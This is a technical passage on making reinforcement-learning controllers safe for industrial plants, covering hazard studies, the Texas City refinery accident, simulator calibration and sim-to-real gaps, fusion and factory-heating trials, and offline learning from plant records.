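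Their own method assumes that similar situations produce similar rewards, with a known limit on how quickly the reward can change. It also assumes that an existing policy works well in familiar situations, and that the system can always abstain, which earns no reward and provides no information. Suppose the column's policy earns 1 point a step at a level of 50%, and the reward can fall by at most 0.1 points for each percentage point the level moves away. At 58%, letting the policy act earns at least 0.2 points a step. At 65%, it could lose up to 0.5 points a step, but that limit is known before the controller tests the policy there.

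Liaw and Plaut proved that this kind of caution is necessary in the worst case, because an algorithm that always acts on its first opportunity can have an infinite expected loss. They also proved that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that it will learn to perform well if every situation is far from the familiar ones. Their positive result weakens exponentially as the number of input variables grows, which limits its use for a plant with hundreds of them.

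Their assumptions also may not hold on real equipment. A pump that starts to draw in vapour can fail abruptly, so the limit on how quickly the reward changes may be too loose to help. On a plant, abstaining means handing control to the fallback controller, which can rescue the column from a critical state but not from a supercritical one.

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that trial and error could damage the learning system or other systems around it. Their algorithm started from a safe but mediocre way of acting and improved on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, also covered safe exploration, with industrial control as one of its examples. It argued that designers can hard-code protection when only a few things can go wrong and they know what those are, as with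 a helicopter flying too close to the ground, but that an agent running a power grid may have too many ways to fail for anyone to list. It also warned that a sustained exploratory plan could do more harm than scattered random actions. On the column, one step of low steam might pass unnoticed, but six in a row would ruin the product.

Later theoretical work was more pessimistic. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presented what it called a fundamental negative result: an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every possible environment must explore so thoroughly that a dangerous environment will eventually destroy or disable it. A plant controller doesn't need that guarantee because it only has to run one plant. In the same year, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) described safe exploration by machines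 deployed in the physical world as a still largely open problem.

### Adapting a hazard study to a learning controller

Since the controller cannot safely discover every hazard itself, people have to look for hazards first. The chemical industry's usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The British company ICI laid the basis for it in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*. A team takes one part of the plant and states what it is meant to do. It then combines a quantity, such as flow, with a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "late", to describe a possible deviation. In the procedure that the University of Idaho teaches, the team looks for each deviation's causes and consequences, judges whether the existing protection is adequate, and suggests improvements.

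A learning controller needs a wider hazard study, because some of its faults start long before it controls any equipment. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, extends the HAZOP method to data collection, training settings and deployment. It also redefines some guide words, so that "less" can mean too little data and "part of" can mean an incomplete definition. Its case study covers only the perception system of an underwater vehicle that finds and enters a dock.

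The controller's actions need their own guide words. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six ways an action can be unsafe: it can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too prolonged or cut short. The list comes from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as failures of control rather than of individual parts. In *RL-STPA* (2026), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues adapt STPA to policies that nobody can read line by line. They divide a task into phases, disturb the sensors and actuators in each phase, and record when the policy acts unsafely, then use those failures to change the reward or the training. They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone and say it cannot provide formal guarantees. On the column, the phases might be startup, steady running, a change of feed and shutdown.

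A few rows of a study for the column might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less steam while the level is high | The controller explores without regard to the liquid on the trays | Liquid drains into the base and the level reaches 90% | No exploration above 65%; a limit on each steam change; the independent trip |
| Wrong level reading | The gauge drifts or sticks | The controller keeps the drain nearly shut and learns from false data | A second gauge of a different type; a comparison of flow in with flow out; learning stops if they disagree |
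| No new setpoint | The controller's computer or network link fails | The feed drops but the steam stays high, the pool boils away and the pump draws in vapour | A timer that hands over to the fallback controller; the low-level alarm |
| Part of the reward missing | Engineers counted product and steam but not wear | The controller swings the steam repeatedly and fatigues the heat exchanger | A cost for each change; a limit on their number; regular inspection |

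Engineers often use layers of protection analysis to check whether the safeguards against the hazards in the table are strong enough. The method multiplies how often a cause occurs by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. Suppose the level rises dangerously once in ten years under conventional control, operators miss the alarm one time in ten, and the trip system fails one time in a hundred. The column would then overfill about once in 10,000 years.

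Adding a controller that chooses a random setpoint 1% of the time introduces about 526 random choices a year. If one in 500 of those choices starts a dangerous rise, there is about one rise a year, and the expected interval between overfills shrinks from 10,000 years to about 1,000. The safeguards are as good as before, but they are needed ten times as often. The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm and the controller use the same level gauge, a false reading can cause the controller to act wrongly and also keep the alarm from sounding.

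### How a misread level led to the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. No AI was involved. The accident began in a distillation tower, and the CSB's 2007 report details how a false level reading contributed to it.

Operators were restarting the tower after maintenance. It was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Staff had reported that the transmitter needed repair, and supervisors had put this off until after the startup. One high-level alarm sounded during the night and stayed on throughout, but a second, separate alarm never sounded. The first alarm was not unusual, because operators usually ran the tower above its specified level during startups.

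In the morning, the operator closed the drain valve after a misunderstanding about where the product should go. Liquid then flowed in for about three hours with little or none flowing out, while the transmitter showed the level falling.

| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

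The operator believed the reading because the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. When he finally opened the drain, this made matters worse for a time. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents expanded and began to boil, so the level kept rising even though the tower now held less liquid. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the overhead pipe. The relief valves opened and sent it to a vent stack, where it erupted like a geyser. The vapour ignited six minutes later.

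Even with the false reading, a simple automatic controller would have opened the drain. The startup procedure called for the drain valve to be in automatic mode with a setpoint of 50%, and the reading stayed well above that all morning. A learning controller might have done worse. If its reward depended on bringing the reading closer to 50%, keeping the drain shut would have appeared to work for three hours, and any later controller trained on the plant's records could have learned the same mistake.

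Comparing the flows would have exposed the problem. The meters showed about 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out, and the actual outflow was even lower. The operator's screen for the outgoing product did not show the inflow. A learning controller should have both figures and a rule that stops it from learning when they don't match.

Startup is a particularly bad time for a controller to explore. Amoco, which owned the refinery before its merger with BP, had found from 15 years of data that incidents were ten times as likely during startups as in normal operation. The CSB also blamed budget cuts, poor training and fatigue among operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. A hazard study that counts operator intervention as a safeguard needs to assess whether the operators on shift will be trained and rested enough to intervene.

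### What the incident databases contain

A brief search of accident reports and two public databases of AI-related harm found no industrial plant accident that anyone had traced to a learning controller. The databases were the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes injury and the disruption of critical infrastructure in its definition of an AI incident.

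The factory cases that turned up mostly involve robots. The AI Incident Database includes a worker killed by a robot at an Indian car-parts factory in 2015 and a death at a different Indian car-parts plant in 2021. Neither account describes a machine that was learning. OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) describes the robot as "likely AI-enabled or automated", which leaves open whether it had learned anything.

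The nearest case is a humanoid robot that thrashed about during a test in China until staff cut the power. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes this to badly tuned balancing algorithms but doesn't establish that the robot was learning at the time. OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) apparently describes the same event as a "rogue" machine trying to free itself, so anyone counting entries could count one malfunction twice. The summaries are also AI-generated.

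This record is weak evidence that learning controllers are safe, because few plants use them and even fewer let them explore. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 such controllers had each run for a year with no known accidents. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one accident per 17 controller-years, even if every accident would have become public with its cause correctly identified.

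An investigator who finds a bad setpoint after an accident may not be able to tell whether it came from exploration, a programming error or a faulty sensor unless the plant recorded what the controller observed and why it acted. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), who runs a company that sells security monitoring for operational systems, Dragos, argues that industry is adopting AI faster than it is improving such monitoring.

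## Building a simulator, training in it and measuring the gap to the plant

A hazard study lists actions that a controller must not try on the plant. The controller can try all of them in a simulator, a computer model of the plant, and flood the column repeatedly without damaging anything. The policy it learns may still work less well on the real column, because no model matches the plant exactly. Engineers call this difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap.

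Simulators also save time. If the column's simulator ran 1,000 times faster than the column, the million decisions that would take 19 years live would take about a week, or a little over eight hours on 20 computers that each ran a copy. *Industrial Plant Controller* (Gooch, 2022), a patent belonging to the equipment supplier Andritz, describes an arrangement of this kind for smelters, pulp mills and refineries, but gives no results from a working plant.

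### Choosing a physics-based, data-driven or hybrid model

A physics-based model starts from conservation laws. For the pool at the base of the column, one of its equations would be:

rate of change of level = (liquid arriving − liquid boiled off − liquid drained) ÷ area of the pool

If 12 cubic metres of liquid arrive each hour, 7 boil off and 4 drain away, the level in a pool with an area of 2 square metres rises by half a metre an hour. Similar equations track the liquid on each tray, the heat and the composition. Such a model can make reasonable predictions for conditions the plant has never been in, as long as the equations still hold.

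Most of the cost is engineers' time. Building and validating a detailed model takes substantial effort, according to Lademann and colleagues, whose factory heating network is the fullest test of a simulator in this section. Computing time adds to the cost, because slow heating and sudden switching together make the equations hard to solve. If the column's simulator ran only 50 times faster than real time, one training run on the 20 computers would take a week, and the 50 runs that a careful comparison of algorithms might need would take almost a year.

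A physics-based model fails when it leaves something out. If the engineers wrote no equation for the liquid on the trays, the simulator will show a deep steam cut as harmless, and adjusting the other equations won't change that.

A data-driven model uses no physical equations. It learns from the plant's records to predict the next readings from recent readings and actions. It takes little work to build if the historian already holds suitable data, and it usually runs fast, but it is unreliable in conditions the records don't cover. If operators have always kept the steam between 8 and 12 tonnes an hour, the model will still produce a prediction for 5 tonnes, with no sign in the output that it is a guess. Past control decisions can also distort what the model learns. Operators open the drain when the level is high, so the records show open drains and high levels together, and a badly built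 model may learn that opening the drain raises the level. Step tests help because the engineer chooses the moves independently of the level.

Hybrid models combine the two. Engineers might write the mass and heat balances themselves and let a neural network estimate how well each tray separates the mixture, which is hard to calculate. Or they can run a slow physical model many times and train a fast network to imitate it, as Evonik did for COMPAS. The fast network has all the physical model's errors and adds some of its own. A learned correction can also include measurement errors, for example if the level gauge drifted while engineers were collecting the data.

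Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the equations describe the process at all. An unknown rate of heat loss is a parameter problem that more data can settle, whereas the missing tray liquid is a structural problem.

### Copying the control system as well as the equipment

Because the column's learning controller acts through PID loops, the simulator must include them. Suppose the distributed control system lets the steam setpoint rise by at most 0.2 tonnes an hour each minute. Raising it from 10 to 12 tonnes an hour then takes ten minutes, the whole interval between two decisions. A controller trained without that limit would learn to act as if the extra steam arrived at once. If the simulator also left out the plant's interlocks, the controller might come to depend on moves that they block.

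The heating network's simulator includes both the supervisory rules and the local control logic, so the controller has the same interface in training as in the factory. The local logic can be hard to reproduce. Lademann and colleagues note that manufacturers often don't disclose how their equipment's built-in controllers work. Engineers then have to infer the logic from recorded responses, which adds another model to calibrate.

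### Calibrating the model and checking it on other data

Calibration means adjusting the unknown parameters until the simulator reproduces the plant's records. A common method is to choose the values that minimise:

sum over all readings of (measured value − simulated value)²

A close fit to those records is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. Engineers therefore keep some data back and test the calibrated model on it. They should keep back whole weeks rather than random readings. Readings a minute apart are nearly identical, so a randomly chosen test reading would closely match some of the calibration data, and the model could pass the test without being accurate on new data.

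Engineers should also validate the model on long runs, because RL trains on long runs and small errors can accumulate over them. Suppose the column's model slightly overestimates the outflow, so that its predicted level falls by an extra 0.1 percentage points at every ten-minute step. An engineer who resets the model to the measured level before each step will find an error of only 0.1 points. If the model runs for 12 hours without correction, the error grows to 7.2 points.

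Totals can hide errors that cancel out. A model that overestimates gas use by 20% during the day and underestimates it by the same amount at night may get the daily total right, but it would be useless to a controller that has to choose when to burn the gas.

A parameter that ends up at the edge of its allowed range is another warning. If engineers allow the heat loss to vary between 1% and 5% and the calibration settles on 5%, the best fit probably lies outside the range. Either the range was wrong, or the heat loss value is compensating for another error, such as a faulty meter or a missing equation. Several parameters of the heating network's simulator ended up at the edge of their ranges, and Lademann and colleagues take this as a sign of unresolved model or measurement error.

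### Training on many versions of the plant

Even a well-calibrated simulator describes the plant as it was when the calibration data were recorded, and since then heat exchangers may have fouled, valves stuck and gauges drifted. Domain randomisation addresses this by training the controller on many versions of the simulator, each with different parameters drawn from ranges that should include the real plant's values. For the column, engineers might vary the heat exchanger's efficiency between 70% and 100%, the delay before the product responds between 40 and 80 minutes, and the bias of the level gauge by up to 3 points either way. A policy that only works with a clean heat exchanger does badly on most of these versions, so training steers the controller away from it. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots, calls the method the "de facto tool" for moving policies out of simulation.

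Faults fit into the same scheme. In Gooch's design, the simulator draws an event from a list at each step. Usually the event changes nothing, but sometimes a piece of equipment fails. The controller can train on a rare failure thousands of times, including failures that would put a real plant out of action, while a human operator may see one once in a career.

Setting the ranges takes judgement, because the real plant may fall outside them if they are too narrow, but if they are too wide, the controller has to handle plants that couldn't exist and will probably run the real one too cautiously. A policy that uses recent history as well as the latest readings can do better, because the last few hours of data can indicate which version of the plant it is running. Bloor and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, in which McClement and colleagues trained a system on a wide variety of simulated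 processes so that it could quickly tune controllers for new ones.

Engineers test the trained policy on conditions they left out of training. They might hold back every case in which the feed changes while the level gauge is stuck, or hold back one fault entirely. A stricter test uses a second simulator with effects that the first one lacks. As and colleagues did this with a model of a racing car, and methods that had stayed within their limits in the training simulator exceeded them in the second. This test doesn't put equipment at risk, and a policy that fails it will probably fail in the plant too.

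### Public test plants

Most researchers have no access to a refinery, so they compare methods on public simulators. The best known is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel of Eastman Chemical published in 1993 in *A Plant-Wide Industrial Process Control Problem*. They based it on a real process and changed the details to protect the company's secrets. Four gases react to form two liquid products. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that returns unused gas to the reactor, and a stripper that cleans the product. A controller can adjust 12 settings, including valve positions, and receives 41 measurements, 19 of which are chemical analyses that arrive 6 or 15 minutes late.

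The process is a demanding test because it is unstable without control and because its recycled gas carries the effects of a mistake in one unit to the others. The simulator shuts the plant down if the reactor's pressure passes 3,000 kilopascals or if certain other readings leave their limits. Downs and Vogel included 20 disturbances, such as a change in feed composition and a sticking valve, so researchers can train a controller on 15 of them and test it on the other five.

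The Industrial Benchmark imitates no plant at all. Siemens researchers built it to reproduce the difficulties they had met in controlling gas and wind turbines, as Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*. The controller adjusts three settings called velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. An outside condition p, which might represent the demand on a power station, changes how the system behaves. One part of the cost is:

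operating cost = exp[(2p + 4 × velocity + 2.5 × gain) ÷ 100]

With all three quantities at 50, the operating cost is about 70. Raising the velocity to 80 increases it to about 233 but lowers the basic measure of fatigue, or wear, from about 61 to 35. The controller therefore has to trade energy against wear, and the reward weights a unit of fatigue three times as heavily as a unit of consumption. A change in operating cost appears in the readings gradually, spread over the period from five to nine steps later, with noise that grows as the cost grows. The controller never sees some of the variables. The shift setting adds another difficulty, because the best policy moves it in a slow cycle instead of holding it at a fixed value.

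Researchers often alter the benchmark, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose step counts appear in the training-time estimates above, criticises the standard reward for encouraging inaction. Its replacement mainly rewards bringing an output to a target of 70 and weights consumption and fatigue at only 0.005 each, which makes the task different from the one Hein and colleagues set.

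Its results are still a useful warning against relying on a single training run. Two of the three algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, either solved the task or got stuck in a poor policy, depending on random choices at the start of training. One failed run drove the output to 100. The researchers then fixed the gain and shift at the values found by the best TD3 run and let an ordinary PID controller handle the velocity. This scored −203, about the same as the best learned policy at −205, while a PID controller with neutral settings scored −292. Where the best settings hardly change, a plant may need RL only to find them, without having a learned policy run the process.

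Researchers can't use either test plant to measure a sim-to-real gap, because neither has a real plant to compare with. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) adds another public benchmark, made of two linked industrial processes, but still calls the move from simulation to real plants a significant hurdle.

### A controller that went from a simulator to a fusion device

One early success came from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas so hot that it would damage any wall it touched. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies in a simulator to command all the control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, with a separate policy for each experiment. When they ran the policies on the machine itself, the policies held the plasma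 in several shapes, and one kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. As and colleagues count this work among the successes of domain randomisation.

Conventional systems first work out the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then correct it. The learned policies went straight from raw measurements to coil commands. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) calls this step groundbreaking and aims to repeat it on DIII-D, a larger American tokamak. Speed matters because instabilities can grow within milliseconds.

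A tokamak suits this approach better than a distillation column does. Physicists know the laws of electromagnetism very well, so there is little structural uncertainty about the magnetic part of the problem. Each experiment on TCV also ends after a couple of seconds, whatever the controller does, while an error in the column's policy might build up for days. If the policy fails on TCV, the operators lose one experiment and can start the next from the same conditions.

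Research has since spread to many machines. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites RL studies for DIII-D, South Korea's KSTAR and the Chinese devices EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U, though at least one of the EXL-50U studies used a simulator calibrated on experiments. The DIII-D group published its demonstration in the journal *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) addressed a type of instability that can end an experiment, rather than the plasma's shape. In September 2026, gHale reported in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* that a Princeton system called PACMAN had worked in five experiments on a real fusion device, while people still set the goals. Researchers still study model error in fusion control, as the title of *Model-resilient multivariable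 tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) suggests.

Refineries could easily copy this field's predict-first experiments, in which researchers commit to the model's prediction before they run the machine. This prevents anyone from adjusting the simulator afterwards and reporting the improved match as a forecast. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) applies the practice to shutting a plasma down in a controlled way.

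### The ETA Research Factory heating network

For industrial plants, the trial that Lademann and colleagues analysed in May 2026 is more informative than the tokamak example, because the controller did well in simulation but worse than the old rules on the real plant. The high-temperature heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt's ETA Research Factory combines the two gas-fired heat-and-power units described earlier with a boiler, a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge, and a second tank that it can't control directly. The network has to supply heat at 70 °C during production and at 55 °C when only the building needs heating.

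In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues report that an earlier version of the simulator underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6% over a 24-hour test. The version used to train the RL controller was within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days of validation. The two tests covered different periods, so they don't show exactly how much the model improved.

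The controller learned with PPO in simulated episodes of seven days, so each included a weekend. Every three minutes, it chose one of three options for each of four devices (the two gas units, the boiler and the storage tank), which gives 81 possible combinations. The reward combined operating costs with penalties for temperature errors, frequent starts and short runs. If the temperature in the uncontrolled tank left its permitted range, the conventional rules took over until it was back within range.

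The researchers compared the trained policy with those conventional rules over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real network:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
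| CO₂ (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18%. On the real network it cost almost 4% more than the rules, and the supply temperature fell short by more than three times as much. RL still did better only on CO₂, by about 1%. The controller ran stably throughout, which Lademann and colleagues count as a success.

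The policy never used the second gas unit and kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging. This steadied the temperatures, much as a larger tank would, but missed the chance to generate electricity when prices were high. Lademann and colleagues offer three connected reasons: the controller received no forecasts of prices or demand, the reward may have given too little weight to delayed savings, and the discount factor gave too little weight to future rewards.

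Those reasons explain why the policy was mediocre, but not the gap between simulation and plant, because the controller behaved the same way in simulation and still beat the rules there. Lademann and colleagues point to the simulator as the source of the gap, since its results didn't fully carry over despite the calibration.

Under the conventional rules, the temperature deviation was 1.1 K in both simulation and reality. Under RL, it was 0.9 K in simulation but 3.5 K in reality. The simulator seems to have been accurate for the way the factory normally runs but not for the way the RL controller ran it. A plausible cause is the controller's constant switching of the storage tank. Hot water sits above cold in the tank, and Lademann and colleagues say that three temperature sensors can't show accurately how much heat it holds. A small error in modelling those layers would have little effect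 under rules that seldom switch the tank, but a much larger one under the RL policy. This explanation is an inference from the published figures, and testing the simulator under rapid switching would settle it.

Three days is also a very short trial. The tanks started at different temperatures for the two controllers, and the extra heat in a hotter tank isn't counted in its controller's costs. Over three days, that heat could easily account for part of a difference of 0.3 ct/kWh, though it is less likely to explain a temperature deviation three times as large. The table also compares 90 simulated days with three real ones, so some of the change may come from factors other than weather, such as prices and demand on those particular days. To isolate the gap, engineers would simulate the same three days from the same starting temperatures.

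The factory is also a testbed, with more sensors than most industrial sites and no customers waiting for its product. Lademann and colleagues expect further technical and organisational problems at a plant in commercial production.

*Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, a companion paper accepted by *Advances in Applied Energy*, describes the original experiments. The accompanying data, released in April as *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement et al., 2026), cover simulated and real runs of RL, MPC and a market-based controller whose components bid against one another. The MPC runs are the first to check. If MPC also lost its advantage on the real network, the problem lies mostly in the modelling. If MPC kept its advantage, the RL policy was unusually sensitive to the model's errors.

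### Why a better average fit may not make a controller safer

A calibration error of 5% is an average over the conditions in the validation data, which are usually set by the conventional controller. The learning controller then takes the plant into other conditions, which the 5% figure does not cover. Training also pushes it towards states where the simulator overestimates the reward, because the policy is trained to maximise simulated reward.

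Suppose one model of the column has an average error of 2% but predicts that a deep steam cut raises the level by 5 points, when it actually raises it by 20. A second model has an average error of 6% but correctly predicts the effect of the steam cut. The first model fits the records better because they contain hardly any deep steam cuts, but a controller trained on the second is less likely to flood the column.

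Domain randomisation helps only partly, because a policy is usually scored by its average over all the simulated versions. Suppose the engineers train on ten versions of the column and allow the level to be outside its band for one minute a day. A policy that keeps the level inside the band in nine versions, but lets it out for eight minutes a day in the tenth, averages 0.8 minutes and passes. If the real column resembles the tenth version, its level will be outside the band for eight minutes a day.

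As and colleagues put a limit on how wrong the simulated figure can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL ÷ (1 − γ)] × average distance between simulated and real next states

Here the cost counts constraint violations, γ is the discount factor, and L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change between nearby states. If γ is 0.99, γ ÷ (1 − γ) is 99, so even a small error at each step allows a large error in the total. The average is over the states the policy visits, so a policy can reduce its risk by staying where the simulator is accurate.

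Nobody knows the distance to the real plant in advance. SPiDR, which stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", uses disagreement among the simulated versions as a substitute. At each step, several versions predict the next state, and the algorithm adds a penalty to the cost:

cost used in training = ordinary cost + λ × variance of the predictions

The variance is summed over all the state variables, and engineers choose λ. For a small change in steam, four versions of the column might predict levels of 51, 52, 52 and 53%, with a variance of 0.7. For a deep cut, they might predict 58, 62, 66 and 70%, with a variance of 26.7. None of these predictions is above the 70% alarm, so the ordinary cost is zero in both cases. But the penalty for the deep cut is 40 times as large, so the controller learns to avoid it unless its total cost is well below the limit.

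In tests by As and colleagues, policies trained entirely in simulation controlled a remote-controlled racing car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it badly on both machines. Those trained with SPiDR met it on both. With SPiDR, the robot completed every trial without a fall, while with an earlier method for handling uncertain models, run with its default settings, it followed the commands in only 12% of trials. SPiDR needed little extra computing, and eight versions were enough for safety in the simulated tests.

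The proof of safety depends on two conditions that a plant may not meet. The penalty has to be at least as large as the real model error, and choosing λ to guarantee that would require data from the real system. Some policy must also exist that satisfies the stricter limit. Even then, the guarantee covers the expected cost, so like other constraints on expected cost, it allows a rare severe violation. The penalty also keeps the controller out of states that are safe but hard to predict. On a column, the most profitable operating point often lies close to flooding, where the versions are likely to disagree most.

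Structural errors are the harder problem. If every version of the simulator leaves out the liquid on the trays, they will all predict that a deep steam cut is harmless, and the penalty will be close to zero where it should be large. A racing-car test by As and colleagues gives some evidence that SPiDR can still help when the simulator lacks relevant physics. The training simulator lacked effects present in the other simulator, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. However, the missing effects may have mattered most in fast manoeuvres, where the versions' predictions already differed. A plant's engineers can't count on that, so they still need the hazard study to identify which physics the simulator must contain.

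Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, add that methods like SPiDR give a guarantee about a training procedure but don't certify the particular policy it produces for the plant where that policy will run. Certifying the policy takes a separate statistical test before release.

### Whether most plants can afford a good simulator

Plant owners may object that all this costs too much. RL is attractive partly because it needs no model of the process, and Bloor and colleagues contrast it with older methods that require slow and expensive modelling. If owners then have to build a detailed simulator to train the controller safely, they lose much of that saving. They could instead give the same model to an MPC controller, which would need no training.

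The objection is right for many plants. Suppose a simulator costs $500,000 to build and $100,000 a year to maintain (both figures are invented). If the controller raised the margin by 1%, the plant from the earlier estimates, with an annual margin of about $175 million, would recover the cost in less than four months. A plant with a margin of $10 million would gain $100,000 a year from the same improvement, which would only pay for the maintenance. That maintenance is necessary. Lademann and colleagues point out that equipment loses efficiency and owners add components or change energy contracts, and that each change may mean adapting the model and retraining the controller.

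Some plants already have part of what they need, such as a design model, a simulator for training operators or the models inside an MPC system. Engineers can also narrow the controller's task. If it may only move the level setpoint between 40 and 60%, the simulator only has to be accurate for that range and for the disturbances that could push the column out of it. The screening test by Schulte and colleagues can show beforehand whether RL is likely to beat MPC by enough to justify the expense.

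Another option is to accept a rough simulator and correct the policy later. Bloor and colleagues describe work on biological batch processes in which Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a policy at length on an approximate model, then adapted it to the true process. The policy outperformed nonlinear MPC. But the second stage is live training, which brings back the risks the simulator was meant to avoid. The approach also suits batch processes better than continuous ones, because each batch gives a fresh start.

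A release test can also make up for a poor simulator. In Tangri and Calliess's method, the simulator's quality doesn't affect the safety guarantee, but it does affect how much data the plant has to collect under its existing controller before a new policy can pass. Saving money on modelling may therefore delay the new policy by months. Lademann and colleagues in Darmstadt plan to try offline RL, which learns from records of the plant's own operation, to depend less on a detailed simulator.

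## Learning from the plant's past records

Offline RL trains a policy only on recorded data, without taking new actions on the plant. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) prefer it to training in a simulator because most chemical processes don't have a detailed dynamic model. Nearly every modern plant already has years of records.

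A plant's data historian stores time-stamped sensor readings, setpoints and valve positions. It doesn't store rewards, so engineers calculate them afterwards, for example from the column's product flow, purity and steam use. They then divide the history into steps, each with a state x, an action u, a reward r and the next state x′. At one decision every ten minutes, a year of the column's history contains 52,560 steps.

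Operators sometimes act on information that the plant's data historian does not record, such as a phone call warning of a change in the feed. These gaps make it harder for a model to separate causes from effects.

Engineers can use the records to fit either a model of the plant, which predicts x′ and r from x and u, or a value function, which estimates the total reward that follows an action. The simplest way to fit a value function is to label each record with the discounted sum of the rewards that came after it, and then fit a regression to those labels. This estimates the value of an action if the plant then continues to run as it did in the past. Q-learning instead assumes that the best available action is taken at every later step, even if nobody has taken that action before.

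### Why the policy prefers a setting nobody has tried

Suppose the column can run with 8, 10 or 12 tonnes of steam an hour, but the records contain only 10 and 12. At 10 tonnes it earned 5 points a step, and at 12 it earned 4. The records don't show that at 8 tonnes the mixture would no longer separate and each step would lose 20 points. For simplicity, assume that the column's state never changes and that the discount factor is 0.9.

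Running at 10 tonnes for ever is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 points. One step at 12 tonnes, followed by 10 tonnes for ever, is worth 4 + 0.9 × 50 = 49. If the value function is a straight line through these two points, it gives 51 for 8 tonnes. Q-learning then uses 51 as the value of the best next action, which raises the estimates for the other two settings, and the line carries the increase back to 8 tonnes:

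| Steam (tonnes an hour) | True value | First estimate | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (never tried) | 25 | 51 | 51.9 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50.9 | 59 |
| 12 | 49 | 49 | 49.9 | 58 |

The true values assume that the column returns to 10 tonnes after one step. The learned policy would instead choose 8 tonnes at every step, with an estimated value of 60 points and an actual value of −200.

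A controller learning on the live column would try 8 tonnes, lose 20 points and correct its estimate. An offline learner can't make that correction, even with more records of the same two settings.

Neural networks don't extrapolate in straight lines, and their estimates for untried actions may be too low as often as too high. But because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose one whose value is overestimated when there are dozens of untried actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) names the underlying problem, distribution shift, as a key challenge for offline RL, since the policy may meet combinations of states and actions that the records barely cover.

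### Keeping the policy close to the evidence

The most cautious remedy is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to copy the recorded actions and ignores the reward, so it can't deliberately improve on the operators. A common compromise maximises the estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the recorded action. If the penalty is the square of the distance in tonnes and the recorded setting is 10 tonnes, the untried setting, 2 tonnes away, scores 51 − 4 = 47, which is less than the recorded setting's 50.

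Other methods change the value estimates. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains that conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions and raises those for recorded ones. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) evaluates only recorded actions. When it estimates a state's value from them, it penalises an estimate that is too low more heavily than one that is too high, so the result lies near the value of the best recorded action. If half the column's records are at 10 tonnes and half at 12, and the penalty for low estimates is nine times as heavy, the state's value comes out at 49, compared with a plain average of 45.

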